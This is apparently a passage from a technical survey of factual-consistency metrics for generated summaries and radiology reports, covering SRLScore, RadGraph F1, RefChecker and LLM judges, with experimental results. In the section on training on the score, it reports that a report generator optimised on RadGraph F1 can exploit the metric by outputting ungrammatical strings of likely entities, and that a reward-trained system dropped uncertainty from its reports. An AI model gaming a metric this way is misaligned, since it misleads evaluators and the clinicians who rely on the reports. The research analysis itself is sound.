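Pooling discards information about which phrases belong together. Suppose an article says, "Solis opened a factory in Porto. Norvent opened an office in Lisbon." The summary "Solis opened a factory in Lisbon" is false, but its pooled score is 1 because Solis is among the agents, the factory is among the things opened, and Lisbon is among the places. SRLScore compares the summary's event with each event in the article separately. The closest match is the opening in Porto, where three of the four roles match, so the credit is 0.75 under exact match.

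Fischer and colleagues saw this kind of error in their own results. They examined 50 summaries that the metric had rated too highly. In 28%, single-word phrases matched although their contexts differed, and in 44%, the metric gave high similarity scores to phrases that seemed randomly paired. They suggested including more of the surrounding sentence when comparing phrases.

On SummEval, the pooled metric had a correlation of 0.13 with human ratings, compared with 0.43 for SRLScore. Pooling may not explain the whole gap, because the two metrics also measured phrase similarity differently. Something else in Fischer and colleagues' setup may have lowered all their scores, since none of the seven metrics they tested on SummEval exceeded 0.24. In the same study, the pooled role metric still did better than the open triplet metric on 373 pairs of sentences, each with one faithful and one unfaithful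 sentence. The role metric scored the faithful sentence higher in 69.4% of pairs and the triplet metric did so in 49.0%, with ties counted as failures.

### Averages and all-or-nothing ratings

Fan and colleagues also looked at XSum summaries on which SRLScore and the raters disagreed strongly. One article reports the retirement of the cricketer Chris Tremlett, a "fast bowler", and its summary calls him "seamer James Tremlett". The raters gave the summary 0, but SRLScore gave it 0.87 because almost everything else matched. Another article says the head of the advertising group Dentsu is to step down after an employee's suicide, and its summary says the chief executive will resign after a worker killed herself. The raters gave this summary 1, but SRLScore gave it 0.10.

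The second case is the familiar problem of paraphrase. Fan and colleagues concluded from cases like the first that people judge whether a summary is completely factual, and that a single mistake can drastically lower their rating. They called this "strike-out scoring". An average of partial credits instead lets correct details partly offset a wrong one.

The format of the ratings explains part of this. Wang and colleagues asked raters for a yes or no on each sentence, and XSum summaries have only one sentence, so a rater who thought the Tremlett summary was mostly right could not give it partial credit. For longer summaries, the ratings are averages over sentences.

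More recent evidence suggests that people often let small errors pass. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) split about 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets, which people had labelled as faithful or not, into about five smaller claims each. Five language models then judged every claim against the source. On both datasets and for all five models, the human label correlated more strongly with the average of the claim judgements than with the lowest one. For the largest model on one dataset, the correlation was 0.47 with the average and 0.34 with the lowest.

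The lowest judgement is more sensitive to the models' mistakes, since one false alarm is enough to mark a sentence unfaithful, so the gap probably overstates how lenient people are. But Zhang and colleagues also checked 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful even though all five models flagged the same claim or claims, and found that nine contained an error.

Some metrics nevertheless use the strict rule. *FIZZ* (2024) splits a summary into short factual statements, estimates how well the article supports each one, and uses the lowest estimate as the score. Applying this rule to the roles in SRLScore, with exact match, would correctly give the Tremlett summary 0. It would also give 0 to the faithful Dentsu summary, and to a summary that got Tremlett's first name right but called him a seamer. Fan and colleagues suspected that strike-out scoring would agree better with human judgments,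 but warned that it needs accurate labelling.

Later work kept the separate roles but replaced the comparison of phrases with a judgement about each role. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, turn each role into a question and answer, and people or language models decide whether the source supports it. One summary said a paraglider fell in the Annalong Valley, but that was where the rescue team had been training, 30 miles from the real site. The answer to "Where did someone fall?" was wrong, though the summary was right that someone fell. In their data, 27% of the verbs and event nouns had some roles that the source supported and some that it didn't.

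The overall score is the share of supported answers, again an average. Cattan and colleagues asked people how much more consistent one summary was than another. The difference between the two summaries' scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their answers when humans judged each role, for 37 pairs of summaries, and 0.54 when GPT-4o judged the roles. An average seems to suit a question about degree, even if it would miss the single error that makes a rater answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

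## RadGraph F1 in summaries of radiology reports

SRLScore must handle any verb on any topic, and it performs worst when two texts word the same fact differently. Radiologists use a smaller vocabulary and many stock phrases, so triplet matching is more likely to work on their reports. A report usually has a "findings" section, which describes what the scan shows, and an "impression", which gives the radiologist's conclusions. The summariser writes the impression from the findings. In the test set of the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR, the findings average 71 words and the impressions 22.

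Chen, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization to Multiple Anatomies*, call the impression the most critical part of the report and note that radiologists typically base it on the patient's condition as well as the findings. A reference impression may therefore contain conclusions that the findings alone don't support. RadGraph F1, the triplet score commonly used for these summaries, takes its gold set from the reference impression, so it measures agreement with the radiologist's conclusions and only indirectly measures whether the findings support the summary.

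### Entities, labels and three relations

RadGraph is both a set of annotated reports and the extractor trained on them. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, mark two kinds of entity, each consisting of one or more adjacent words. Anatomy entities are body parts, such as "lung". Observation entities are things like "effusion" (a build-up of fluid), and each has a label: definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the entities:

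- **Located at** links an observation to a body part, as in (effusion, located at, base).
- **Modify** links a word to the one it qualifies, as in (small, modify, effusion).
- **Suggestive of** links an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as in (opacity, suggestive of, pneumonia).

With so few relations, "at the base" and "in the base" can both become "located at". The labels also deal with negation, which SRLScore misses when a summary drops a "not". In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier score that at first matched only the names of entities. In their example, a generated report describes a growing left pleural effusion and the reference states that there is none, yet "pleural" and "effusion" still matched. They added a second model to catch such contradictions.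 RadGraph labels the effusion as present in one report and absent in the other, so it doesn't match.

Three radiologists annotated 500 MIMIC-CXR reports for developing the extractor. For the test set, two radiologists independently annotated 50 more reports from MIMIC-CXR and 50 from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. These are the micro F1 scores:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
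| Extractor, entities | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Extractor, relations | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Radiologist benchmark, relations | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On CheXpert the extractor came close to the radiologists, partly because they agreed less with each other there.

These extraction errors lower RadGraph F1 mainly when the summary and the reference are worded differently. If a summary repeats the reference word for word, the extractor makes the same mistakes in both texts and the score is still 1, much as FactSumm's extractor found the same nonsensical triplets in both texts about Messi. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* therefore overstates the problem when it argues that the errors put the highest achievable score well below 1, even for a perfectly faithful report.

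The extractor is less reliable outside the reports it learned from. In *FactReranker*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023) omitted RadGraph scores for OpenI, another chest X-ray collection, because they considered the metric ineffective there. Chen and colleagues also used the metric on CT and MRI reports. The highest score any model achieved was 43.0 out of 100 for chest X-rays, but 16.1 for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. ROUGE was also much lower for the abdominal scans, so the summaries probably differed more from the references, but extraction errors may account for part of the gap. One radiologist looked over the extractor's output on the new types of scan, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the metric systematically.

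### Three levels of matching

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) defines three versions of the score. Each turns the two texts into sets of items and computes F1 from the items that match exactly.

- **Entity level:** an item is an entity and its label.
- **Partial level:** an item also records whether the entity has any relation, but not which one.
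- **Complete level:** an item contains the entity, its label, the relation and the entity at the other end. An entity without a relation has an item with just its name and label.

In the paper's worked example, a relation counts only for the entity where it starts. In "right lobe", "right" has a relation because it modifies "lobe", but "lobe" has none.

Suppose the reference is "effusion at the base, nodule at the apex" and the summary swaps the two locations. At the entity level, both texts give (effusion, present), (nodule, present), (base, anatomy) and (apex, anatomy), so F1 is 1. The partial level adds a "yes" to the effusion and the nodule and a "no" to the base and the apex in both texts, so F1 is still 1 even though both locations are wrong.

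At the complete level, the reference has these four items:

- (effusion, present, located at, base)
- (nodule, present, located at, apex)
- (base, anatomy)
- (apex, anatomy)

After the exchange, the two anatomy items still match but the effusion and nodule items do not, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The table also includes two other summaries, one that mentions the effusion and the nodule without their locations, and one that says "no effusion at the base" but describes the nodule correctly.

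| Level | Places exchanged | Places left out | Effusion denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Partial | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Complete | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

At the partial level, a summary with two wrong locations gets full marks, while one that omits both locations gets none, because an observation without a location has no relation and so doesn't match. Denying the effusion lowers the score by only a quarter at every level because all items have the same weight, though a radiologist would probably consider it a serious error.

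Only the complete level compares whole fact triplets, yet the partial level is widely used. Xie and colleagues used the partial level to score their summaries, and Ranjit, Srivastav and Ganu (2024) used it for *RadPhi-3*, a small language model for radiology. The choice of level greatly affects the score. On the same reports, one of Delbrouck and colleagues' systems scored 37.1 at the entity level, 34.7 at the partial level and 23.5 at the complete level.

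A fourth version, which *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* attributes to Yu and colleagues, averages one F1 for entities and another for relations. It gives 0.5 when the places are swapped (1 for entities and 0 for relations) and 0.33 when they are left out. In *RadEval*, which presents a toolkit of many radiology metrics, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that such differences make published scores hard to compare.

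Standard phrasing reduces the problem of paraphrase but doesn't remove it. Xie and colleagues list partial-level scores for candidate summaries of a normal chest X-ray, where the reference is "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process":

| Candidate | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|
| No acute cardiopulmonary process | 100 |
| No acute intrathoracic process | 66.7 |
| No evidence of acute process | 40 |
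| Unremarkable chest x-ray | 0 |

The reference has three entities: "acute", "cardiopulmonary" and "process". Dropping "cardiopulmonary" removes one and leaves "process" without a relation, so only "acute" still matches. The last candidate would mean much the same to a doctor as the reference, but shares no entities with it.

Such short impressions count as much as long ones in Yu and colleagues' version, which macro-averages results by taking the mean F1 of a system's reports. The extractor's scores of 0.82 and 0.73, by contrast, are micro-averages.

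### Training on the score

Delbrouck and colleagues also used the score as a training reward, but for systems that generate the findings from an X-ray image rather than summarise them. They first trained each system to reproduce reference reports word by word. The system then generated its own reports, and further training made a report more likely if it scored higher than a baseline report from the same system, and less likely if it scored lower.

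These are the results on MIMIC-CXR. CheXbert F1 is a separate metric that compares which of five common conditions the two reports mention.

| Reward | Entity | Partial | Complete | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 44.8 |
| Entity level | 36.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 59.4 |
| Partial level | 37.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 | 62.2 |
| Complete level | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.8 | 51.4 |

Training with the complete-level reward, the strictest one, raised the complete-level score by only 0.3 points more than training with the partial-level reward did, but CheXbert F1 was 10.8 points lower. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the complete-level reward gives too little credit to reports that are partly right. Only 20.4% of the relations their system generated were correct at the complete level.

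Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a system trained only on RadGraph F1 can learn to exploit the score by abandoning grammar and stringing together likely entities, as in "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". They prevented this by giving RadGraph F1 slightly less than half of the weight in training. They gave equal weight to BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word embeddings, and the remaining 1% to the original word-by-word objective.

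The mixture kept the reports readable, but the system with the partial-level reward stopped expressing uncertainty. Its recall for uncertain observations fell from 3% to zero, and 30% of the words labelled uncertain in the references appeared in its reports as definitely present or absent. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" instead of "possible pneumonia" might treat the patient differently. Uncertain observations make up only about 4% of the entities in RadGraph's test reports, so a system that ignores them loses little reward.

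### Choosing among candidate summaries

FactReranker uses RadGraph F1 to choose among a summariser's outputs, leaving the summariser itself unchanged. BART, a pretrained language model, generates ten candidate impressions from the findings. Because the reference impression is not available when the system is in use, a second model predicts its RadGraph items. FactReranker then picks the candidate with the highest F1 against the predicted items.

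The table compares this method on MIMIC-CXR with BART's own first choice and with a summariser trained on RadGraph F1 as a reward:

| Method | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 45.1 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| RadGraph reward | 48.2 | 74.9 | 52.0 |
| FactReranker | 53.2 | 76.4 | 55.9 |

Xie and colleagues also tried picking the candidate that best matched the items in the findings. The chosen summaries scored 38.2 against the reference, lower than the 44.3 for BART's top-ranked candidate. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less faithful. F1 against a long source is higher for summaries that repeat more of it, as with news articles, but a radiologist leaves most of the findings out of the impression.

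If a system was trained on a score or used it to select its output, a rise in that score is weak evidence that its summaries are more factually accurate. The gains in CheXbert F1 are stronger evidence because neither system optimised it directly. But CheXbert F1, ROUGE and RadGraph F1 all compare the summary with the same reference. If radiologists often add a conclusion that isn't in the findings, a system can raise all three scores by learning to predict it.

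Human judgement is a better check. Delbrouck and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare reports for up to 100 X-rays. On average, both preferred the system trained with the partial-level reward to one from Miura and colleagues. Miura's system had also been trained with a factual reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much either reward helped compared with none.

### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

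Most evidence on whether RadGraph F1 detects errors comes from ReXVal, a dataset from the same 2023 study by Yu and colleagues. It has 50 chest X-rays, each with a reference report and four candidate reports, and six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reports that, in this study, RadGraph F1 agreed with the radiologists better than any other single metric and was beaten only by RadCliQ, a combination of metrics that includes it. *FineRadScore* (2024) reports a Kendall rank correlation of 0.528 for RadGraph on 40 of the 200 candidates (95% interval 0.357 to 0.687).

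The candidates were human-written reports on other patients, which Yu and colleagues selected because they scored highly against the reference on one of four metrics, including RadGraph F1. Report length also complicates the result. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that a report with more findings offers more opportunities for counted errors. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) found that length alone had a correlation of 0.546 with the number of errors in ReXVal, about as high as RadGraph's. A metric could therefore appear to detect errors partly because it responds to length.

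To reduce this problem, Schwartz and colleagues compared only candidates for the same X-ray and measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the one with fewer errors, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. GREEN, RadFact and CRIMSON use language models to compare the candidate with the reference.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
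| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| BERTScore | 56.0% | 55.3% | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% |

RadGraph F1 did better than ROUGE-L overall but was no better than chance at ranking candidates by their omissions. This may be because F1 also penalizes false findings, so a candidate with few omissions can still score badly. The figures are uncertain because the test used only 50 X-rays. Schwartz and colleagues' own metric, RadRef, which compares a report with the image instead of a reference, agreed with the radiologists 73.1% of the time, with an interval from 60.9% to 84.4%. The 8.6-point gap between RadGraph F1 and GREEN could therefore be partly due to chance. The comparison also leaves out errors of location, so it doesn't test the weakness of the partial level.

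RadGraph F1 performs worse on machine-written reports. Xu and colleagues collected 624 candidates from three systems, covering 148 findings sections and 60 impressions, and had radiologists mark the clinically significant errors. They correlated each metric with the number of errors, so a good metric has a negative correlation. GREEN's correlation was −0.183, and RadGraph F1's was −0.011, with an interval from −0.068 to 0.048. Pooling findings and impressions of very different lengths may hide some agreement, but GREEN's figure was pooled in the same way.

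The test on 60 impressions is the closest of these to summarisation, although the systems wrote the impressions from images rather than findings. When Xu and colleagues compared candidates for the same study, the three metrics that agreed best with radiologists on impressions were BERTScore (−0.225), ROUGE (−0.215) and a version of BERTScore trained on radiology reports (−0.206). RadGraph was not among them. The intervals are wide, but this subset gives no sign that matching clinical entities works better than matching words.

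In Schwartz and colleagues' second study, two radiologists checked 100 machine-written reports. On omissions, RadGraph F1 agreed with one radiologist 60.3% of the time, which was significantly better than chance, and with the other 50.4% of the time, which was not. On false findings, it agreed with them 42.9% and 57.7% of the time, and neither rate was distinguishable from chance. The metric CRIMSON reached 75.8% and 76.0% on false findings. The radiologists often disagreed with each other, so no metric could have matched both perfectly.

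### Language models as judges

The newest metrics use a language model to match the findings in two reports by meaning. *RadMatch* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 with radiologists' error counts on ReXVal, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. The metric reached 0.52 on Xu and colleagues' data, more than twice the best earlier result. Because RadMatch counts errors, report length may also contribute to its agreement, but length is unlikely to explain its whole lead over GREEN, which had 0.63 on ReXVal.

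Metrics that use language models also did better in other tests from 2026. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) tested how well metrics recognise clinically significant errors, and RadGraph scored 28.5 and RadFact 68.0. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces a metric of the same name and includes 30 test cases in which three chest radiologists had agreed on how the candidate reports compared. CRIMSON was the only metric to get all 30 right, though the cases came from the same paper.

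Xu and colleagues mention the cost of language models, their inconsistent output and the privacy risk of sending patient data to an outside company. GREEN avoids the privacy risk because hospitals can run it locally. Performance can also vary with the type of scan. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna and Wilkens (2026) tested four existing judges beyond chest X-rays and found GREEN more robust than newer metrics designed for chest images.

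RadGraph F1 did better in a test of whether metrics reward empty reports. Schwartz and colleagues compared reports from MAIRA-2, a system that writes reports from X-rays, with an empty report containing no findings. With ties counted as half a win, the empty report won 54.7% of the time under CRIMSON, 10.7% under GREEN and 6.7% under RadGraph F1. An empty report has no items to match, so its RadGraph F1 is zero. CRIMSON agreed best with radiologists overall in Schwartz and colleagues' ReXVal comparison, but a system trained on it might learn to leave findings out.

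## RefChecker: triplets judged by a language model

Most of the metrics so far compare two sets of triplets, so a faithful statement scores badly whenever the two texts lead to different triplets. RefChecker, a tool from Amazon described in *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024), uses only one set. An extractor turns the generated text into triplets, and a checker compares each triplet with the full text of a reference, which for a summary is the source document. A good checker can detect that "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" follows from "Obama was born in Hawaii", a pair that scored zero under exact match.

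### The two prompts

An earlier version of the paper, *REFCHECKER* (2024), prints the instructions for both steps. The extraction prompt contains a question and a model's answer, and instructs the extractor to write one triplet per line. The extractor must ignore whether the answer is true, because correcting an error would hide it from the checker. The prompt then gives two examples. One turns a short description of Tesla's Optimus robot into seven triplets. In the other, the whole answer is "11 years", and the subject of the triplet, Andre Weiss's time at the University of Dijon, comes from the question.

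The checking prompt contains the question, the reference text and a single triplet. The checker must answer with one word:

- **Entailment** if any passage supports the triplet.
- **Contradiction** if no passage supports it and at least one contradicts it.
- **Neutral** if the reference neither supports nor contradicts it.

The prompt also tells the checker not to use its own knowledge. The order of the rules affects the verdict when a source is inconsistent. For example, if an article first reports 40 deaths and later corrects the number to 14, a summary that says 40 still counts as entailed.

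The checker can be a large language model such as GPT-4 or a smaller model trained to judge whether one text supports another, such as RoBERTa-NLI or AlignScore. The small models only accept short passages, so RefChecker splits a long source into pieces and combines the results. The checker may then miss support for a fact that depends on two distant sentences.

### What the three labels add

Suppose an article contains the four gold triplets for Summary A from the worked example. The table lists A's three triplets and two more, one invented and one a faithful paraphrase. For each, it shows the group assigned under Zhu and colleagues' relation matching rate and the label a perfect checker would give.

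| Triplet in the summary | Matching against the article's triplets | Checker's label |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana Ruiz, founded, Solis) | Correct hit | Entailment |
| (Solis, based in, Madrid) | Wrong hit | Contradiction |
| (Norvent, acquired, Solis) | Miss | Contradiction |
| (Solis, has shares listed in, New York) | Miss | Neutral |
| (Norvent, has, a staff of 200) | Miss | Entailment |

The three misses are a distortion, an invention and a faithful statement, and each receives a different label. The contradiction and neutral labels correspond to the narrower definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, respectively.

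If summary $i$ has $C_i$ triplets, of which $C_i^y$ have label $y$, the rate for that label is

$$r_i^y=\frac{C_i^y}{C_i}$$

For this summary, the rates are 0.4 for entailment, 0.4 for contradiction and 0.2 for neutral. The entailment rate is triplet precision against the source. Hu and colleagues add the other two rates to get a hallucination rate, here 0.6. *Enoki* (2026), a later detector, also adds the checker's scores for contradiction and neutral. To rate a system, RefChecker macro-averages the rates over all responses with at least one triplet and reports refusals separately as an abstention rate.

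Another possible rule is to score entailment as 1, neutral as 0 and contradiction as −1, and average the scores, which gives 0 for this summary. A strict rule is to give the whole summary its worst label, which here is contradiction.

A matching metric can also separate the two kinds of hallucination if it adds an entailment model. *FactAlign* (Rashad, Zahran and colleagues, 2024) compares each generated triplet with the most similar source triplet. If the two are not similar enough, an entailment model checks whether the generated triplet contradicts any source triplet. This method classified hallucinations in XSum summaries with an F1 of 0.825. However, the entailment model receives only triplets, so it cannot detect a contradiction with a fact that the extractor missed. FactAlign also drops every triplet whose subject or object is not a named entity, which would exclude the triplet about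 Norvent's staff of 200.

The neutral label is difficult for checkers to apply correctly. Annotators gave it to 2,622 triplets in Hu and colleagues' benchmark. Claude 2, tested as a checker in the preprint, labelled only 226 of these as neutral, 1,830 as contradictions and 566 as entailed.

One reason is that checkers did not rely only on the reference. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo blank out the relevant words in the reference, so that the correct label became "neutral". For GPT-3.5's responses to prompts that included a reliable text, the GPT-4 checker still labelled 37% of the triplets "entailment", and Claude 2 labelled 61% that way. Some of those labels may have been right, since the blanking could have left other clues. But a checker that relies on knowledge from its training measures factuality instead of faithfulness. Both checkers date from 2023, and newer models may follow the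 instruction better.

### The 2024 benchmark

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 prompts, 100 for each of three settings: answering questions from memory, answering them with the help of retrieved web pages, and working from a reliable text. Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, produced 2,100 responses. Claude 2 extracted about 11,000 triplets from these responses, and six specialists in language processing labelled them. Two annotators independently labelled 23% of the triplets and agreed on 95% of those.

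Only the reliable-text setting includes summarisation, and it also covers question answering and information extraction, so fewer than 700 of the responses are summaries. There are no separate results for them. The texts in this setting were also short, averaging under 300 words. For each setting, the team picked the 100 prompts out of 1,000 on which four models seemed to hallucinate most, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

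The extractor's precision is the share of its triplets that faithfully represent the response, and its recall is the share of the response's claims that it captures. When people checked 30 samples, GPT-4 had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 92.2%. In the main evaluation, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its figures were 92.4% and 88.6%, so about one claim in nine went unchecked. A fine-tuned version of Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, came close with 90.5% and 84.8%, and took 1.7 seconds per item instead of 8.7.

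These are the Pearson correlations between each method's hallucination rates and the rates from human labels. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with the same model's other answers to the same question. FActScore and FacTool check short claims.

| Method | From memory | Web pages | Reliable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.354 | 0.363 | 0.402 |
| FActScore | 0.426 | 0.334 | 0.278 |
| FacTool | 0.598 | 0.464 | 0.314 |
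| RefChecker with GPT-4 | 0.840 | 0.646 | 0.586 |
| RefChecker with open models | 0.758 | 0.539 | 0.463 |

Hu and colleagues report that RefChecker leads the best alternative by 18.2 to 27.2 points (hundredths of a correlation). But the larger figure is its lead over FacTool on reliable texts, where the strongest earlier method was SelfCheckGPT, which RefChecker led by 18.4 points. Part of the lead comes from the choice of model, because SelfCheckGPT and FActScore used ChatGPT as the checker. With open models, RefChecker's lead on reliable texts was 6.1 points. The extractor also mattered. When the preprint paired the GPT-4 checker with Claude 2 as the extractor, the lead on web pages was only 6.8 points.

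### Triplets against sentences and short claims

Hu and colleagues illustrate the choice of unit with a response that says the English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls originally performed "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983. Only the year is wrong. As one sentence, the response is simply false. Their split into short claims gives five, of which one is false, but some of these overlap. One claim is that the band originally performed the song, and another is just that the song "was originally performed". The split into triplets gives three:

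- (I Ran, originally performed by, A Flock of Seagulls)
- (I Ran, released in, 1983)
- (A Flock of Seagulls, is, English new wave band)

The triplets don't repeat each other, and the error is easy to find. But the extraction has also changed the claim, since the response gave 1983 as the year of the performance, not the release. If a band first performed a song in one year and released it in the next, this change could turn a true statement into a false one.

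To compare the units, Hu and colleagues had checkers label whole responses, sentences, short claims and triplets, and then gave each response the worst label given to any of its units. The table shows macro-F1 in % (the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels). The six checkers are GPT-4, AlignScore, RoBERTa-NLI and three based on Mistral.

| Checker | Response | Sentence | Short claim | Triplet |
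|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| Mean of six checkers | 47.5 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 57.4 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |

The paper reports that triplets gain 4 to 9 points over the other units. The gain over sentences is the smallest, at 4.0 points on average and 2.1 for GPT-4. Claude 2 did worse on triplets than on sentences. The preprint includes it, which lowers the average gain over sentences to 2.6 points, but the published comparison leaves it out. The test may also favour triplets, because the annotators had labelled triplets and not sentences or short claims.

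Later evidence suggests that triplets are more useful for locating errors than for detecting them. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, check triplets without any source. They have a model answer the same prompt several times and test whether each triplet from the first answer recurs in the others. If $N$ is the number of extra answers and $n(f)$ is how many of them contain triplet $f$, the simplest version of the score is

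$$H(f)=1-\frac{n(f)}{N}$$

A higher score means the triplet is more likely to be a hallucination. In another version, a language model judges whether each extra answer supports the triplet.

To flag false sentences, the method gives each sentence the score of its worst triplet. Using triplets made little difference to detection compared with SelfCheckGPT, which judges whole sentences. On generated biographies, the best version of the method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 92.5 out of 100, and SelfCheckGPT had 93.6. On answers to more varied questions, the best version scored 48.5 and SelfCheckGPT scored 46.9.

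Triplets helped more with correction. When GPT-4o revised the biographies without being told what was wrong, 23% of the revised sentences were factual. Giving it a list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and giving it a list of suspect triplets raised it to 31%. The exact gains are uncertain because GPT-4o also judged the corrected sentences, and Sawczyn and colleagues chose the thresholds for suspicion on the same data.

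FactSelfCheck suits questions that have no reference. It is a poor test of a summary's faithfulness, because a model that makes the same error about the article every time will look consistent.

Some newer work on checking against a source favors short claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has a language model copy claims word for word from the text, so that the checker evaluates the original wording rather than a silently corrected paraphrase. A rule like this would have prevented the change from "performed" to "released".

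### False alarms

RefChecker's checking prompt did badly in a later test on biomedical text. Osmanaj's TU Wien thesis, *Offene Informationsextraktion zur Faktenprüfung großer Sprachmodelle* (2025), applied the prompt to 731 triplets from answers about thyroid research. A language model had written the answers with deliberate errors, and about a sixth of the triplets were false. The prompt caught every false triplet but accepted only 24% of the correct ones.

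That result can't hold everywhere. In Hu and colleagues' reliable-text setting, roughly 85% of the triplets were entailed and GPT-4 labeled 80% of all triplets correctly, so it cannot have rejected three quarters of the entailed ones. (Always answering "entailment" would have been right slightly more often than GPT-4, so macro-F1 is a better measure than accuracy here.) The biomedical answers may have been harder to judge, and their labels relied partly on a language model.

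Osmanaj also extracted triplets from the reference and had GPT-4o compare the two sets. With detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o caught 88% of the false triplets and accepted 82% of the correct ones. With a brief prompt, it caught 45% and accepted 95%. The wording of the prompt therefore greatly affects the hallucination rate that such a checker reports.

Even the better prompt produced many false alarms, because correct triplets were much more common than false ones. Of the 214 triplets it flagged, 108 were correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found a similar result for claims instead of triplets. In the best of its four setups, an audit confirmed 50.6% of the flagged claims as hallucinations, so counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would roughly double the apparent number of errors.

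### What a triplet leaves out

A checker cannot detect an error when the extractor has removed the evidence for it. For example, the sentence "The drug may have reduced deaths among men over 60, the company said" could be shortened to the triplet (the drug, reduced, deaths), which omits the uncertainty ("may have"), the scope ("among men over 60") and the attribution ("the company said").

Suppose this sentence appears in an article, and one summary repeats it while another says, "The drug reduced deaths." If the extractor produces the short triplet from both summaries, the checker cannot distinguish them. A strict checker labels the triplet "neutral" and penalises the faithful summary, while a lenient one labels it "entailment" and accepts the exaggeration. Matching against triplets from the article would not help, because the article's sentence would lose the same details and both summaries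 would get full marks.

Keeping more of the sentence helps only with the details that are kept:

| Triplet | A distortion that gives the same triplet |
|---|---|
| (the drug, reduced, deaths among men over 60) | "The drug reduced deaths among men over 60." |
| (the drug, may have reduced, deaths among men over 60) | "The drug may have reduced deaths among men over 60, independent researchers said." |
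| (the company, said, the drug may have reduced deaths among men over 60) | None of these |

A lost negation does more damage. Suppose the article says, "The drug did not reduce deaths among women," and the summary repeats this. If the extractor drops the "not" from the summary's claim, the checker will probably label a faithful sentence as a contradiction. Dropping the "not" from a false summary, as with "Solis did not acquire Norvent", is more dangerous because it makes the summary look correct.

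The extractor can keep the negation in the relation, as in (the drug, did not reduce, deaths), but then it must also keep the scope. Without "among women", the triplet means that the drug did not reduce deaths at all, although it may have reduced them among men.

A triplet can also leave out the date, as with France's population. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 but not in 2022.

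One remedy is to use longer components. Osmanaj's extraction prompt requires subjects and objects that make sense without the surrounding text. In one example, findings about the hormone T3 suggest something about heart muscle, and a careless triplet makes T3, rather than the findings, the subject of "suggest". The corrected triplet has the whole finding, 15 words long, as its subject. Such a triplet is almost a full sentence, so a "neutral" label no longer shows which detail is wrong, and exact matching would rarely succeed.

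Qualifiers store details separately, which keeps the core triplet short. The verification step in TriQua, the method of Liu and colleagues, can then mark whether the core or a particular qualifier is wrong. For the drug sentence, the qualifiers might be "possible", "men over 60" and "according to the company". The checker would still have to judge the core together with "possible", because the article does not support (the drug, reduced, deaths) on its own. Using qualifiers also requires more extraction and more judgements, and so adds chances for error in both.

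Even without qualifiers, checking small units takes a lot of computation. The training data for *Enoki* contain 36,865 triplets from 5,474 sentences. RefChecker's prompt checks one triplet at a time and includes the reference text each time, so checking these triplets would take about 6.7 times as many calls as checking the sentences. Osmanaj's method makes fewer calls by checking many triplets in each one.

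### Recall without matching

RefChecker needs no gold triplets, but without them it cannot measure recall directly. It labels only the claims in the summary, and Hu and colleagues say they do not consider what the summary omits. A summary can therefore do well by stating few facts, as it can with Goodrich and colleagues' score.

A language model can also check for omissions if someone supplies the gold triplets. *VibeSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, does this with an average of 298 gold triplets per task, which experts wrote. The agent presents its findings as triplets, and a language model judges whether they cover each gold triplet. A gold triplet counts as covered if:

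- a generated triplet expresses the same information;
- a generated triplet contains that information and more;
- several generated triplets cover it together; or
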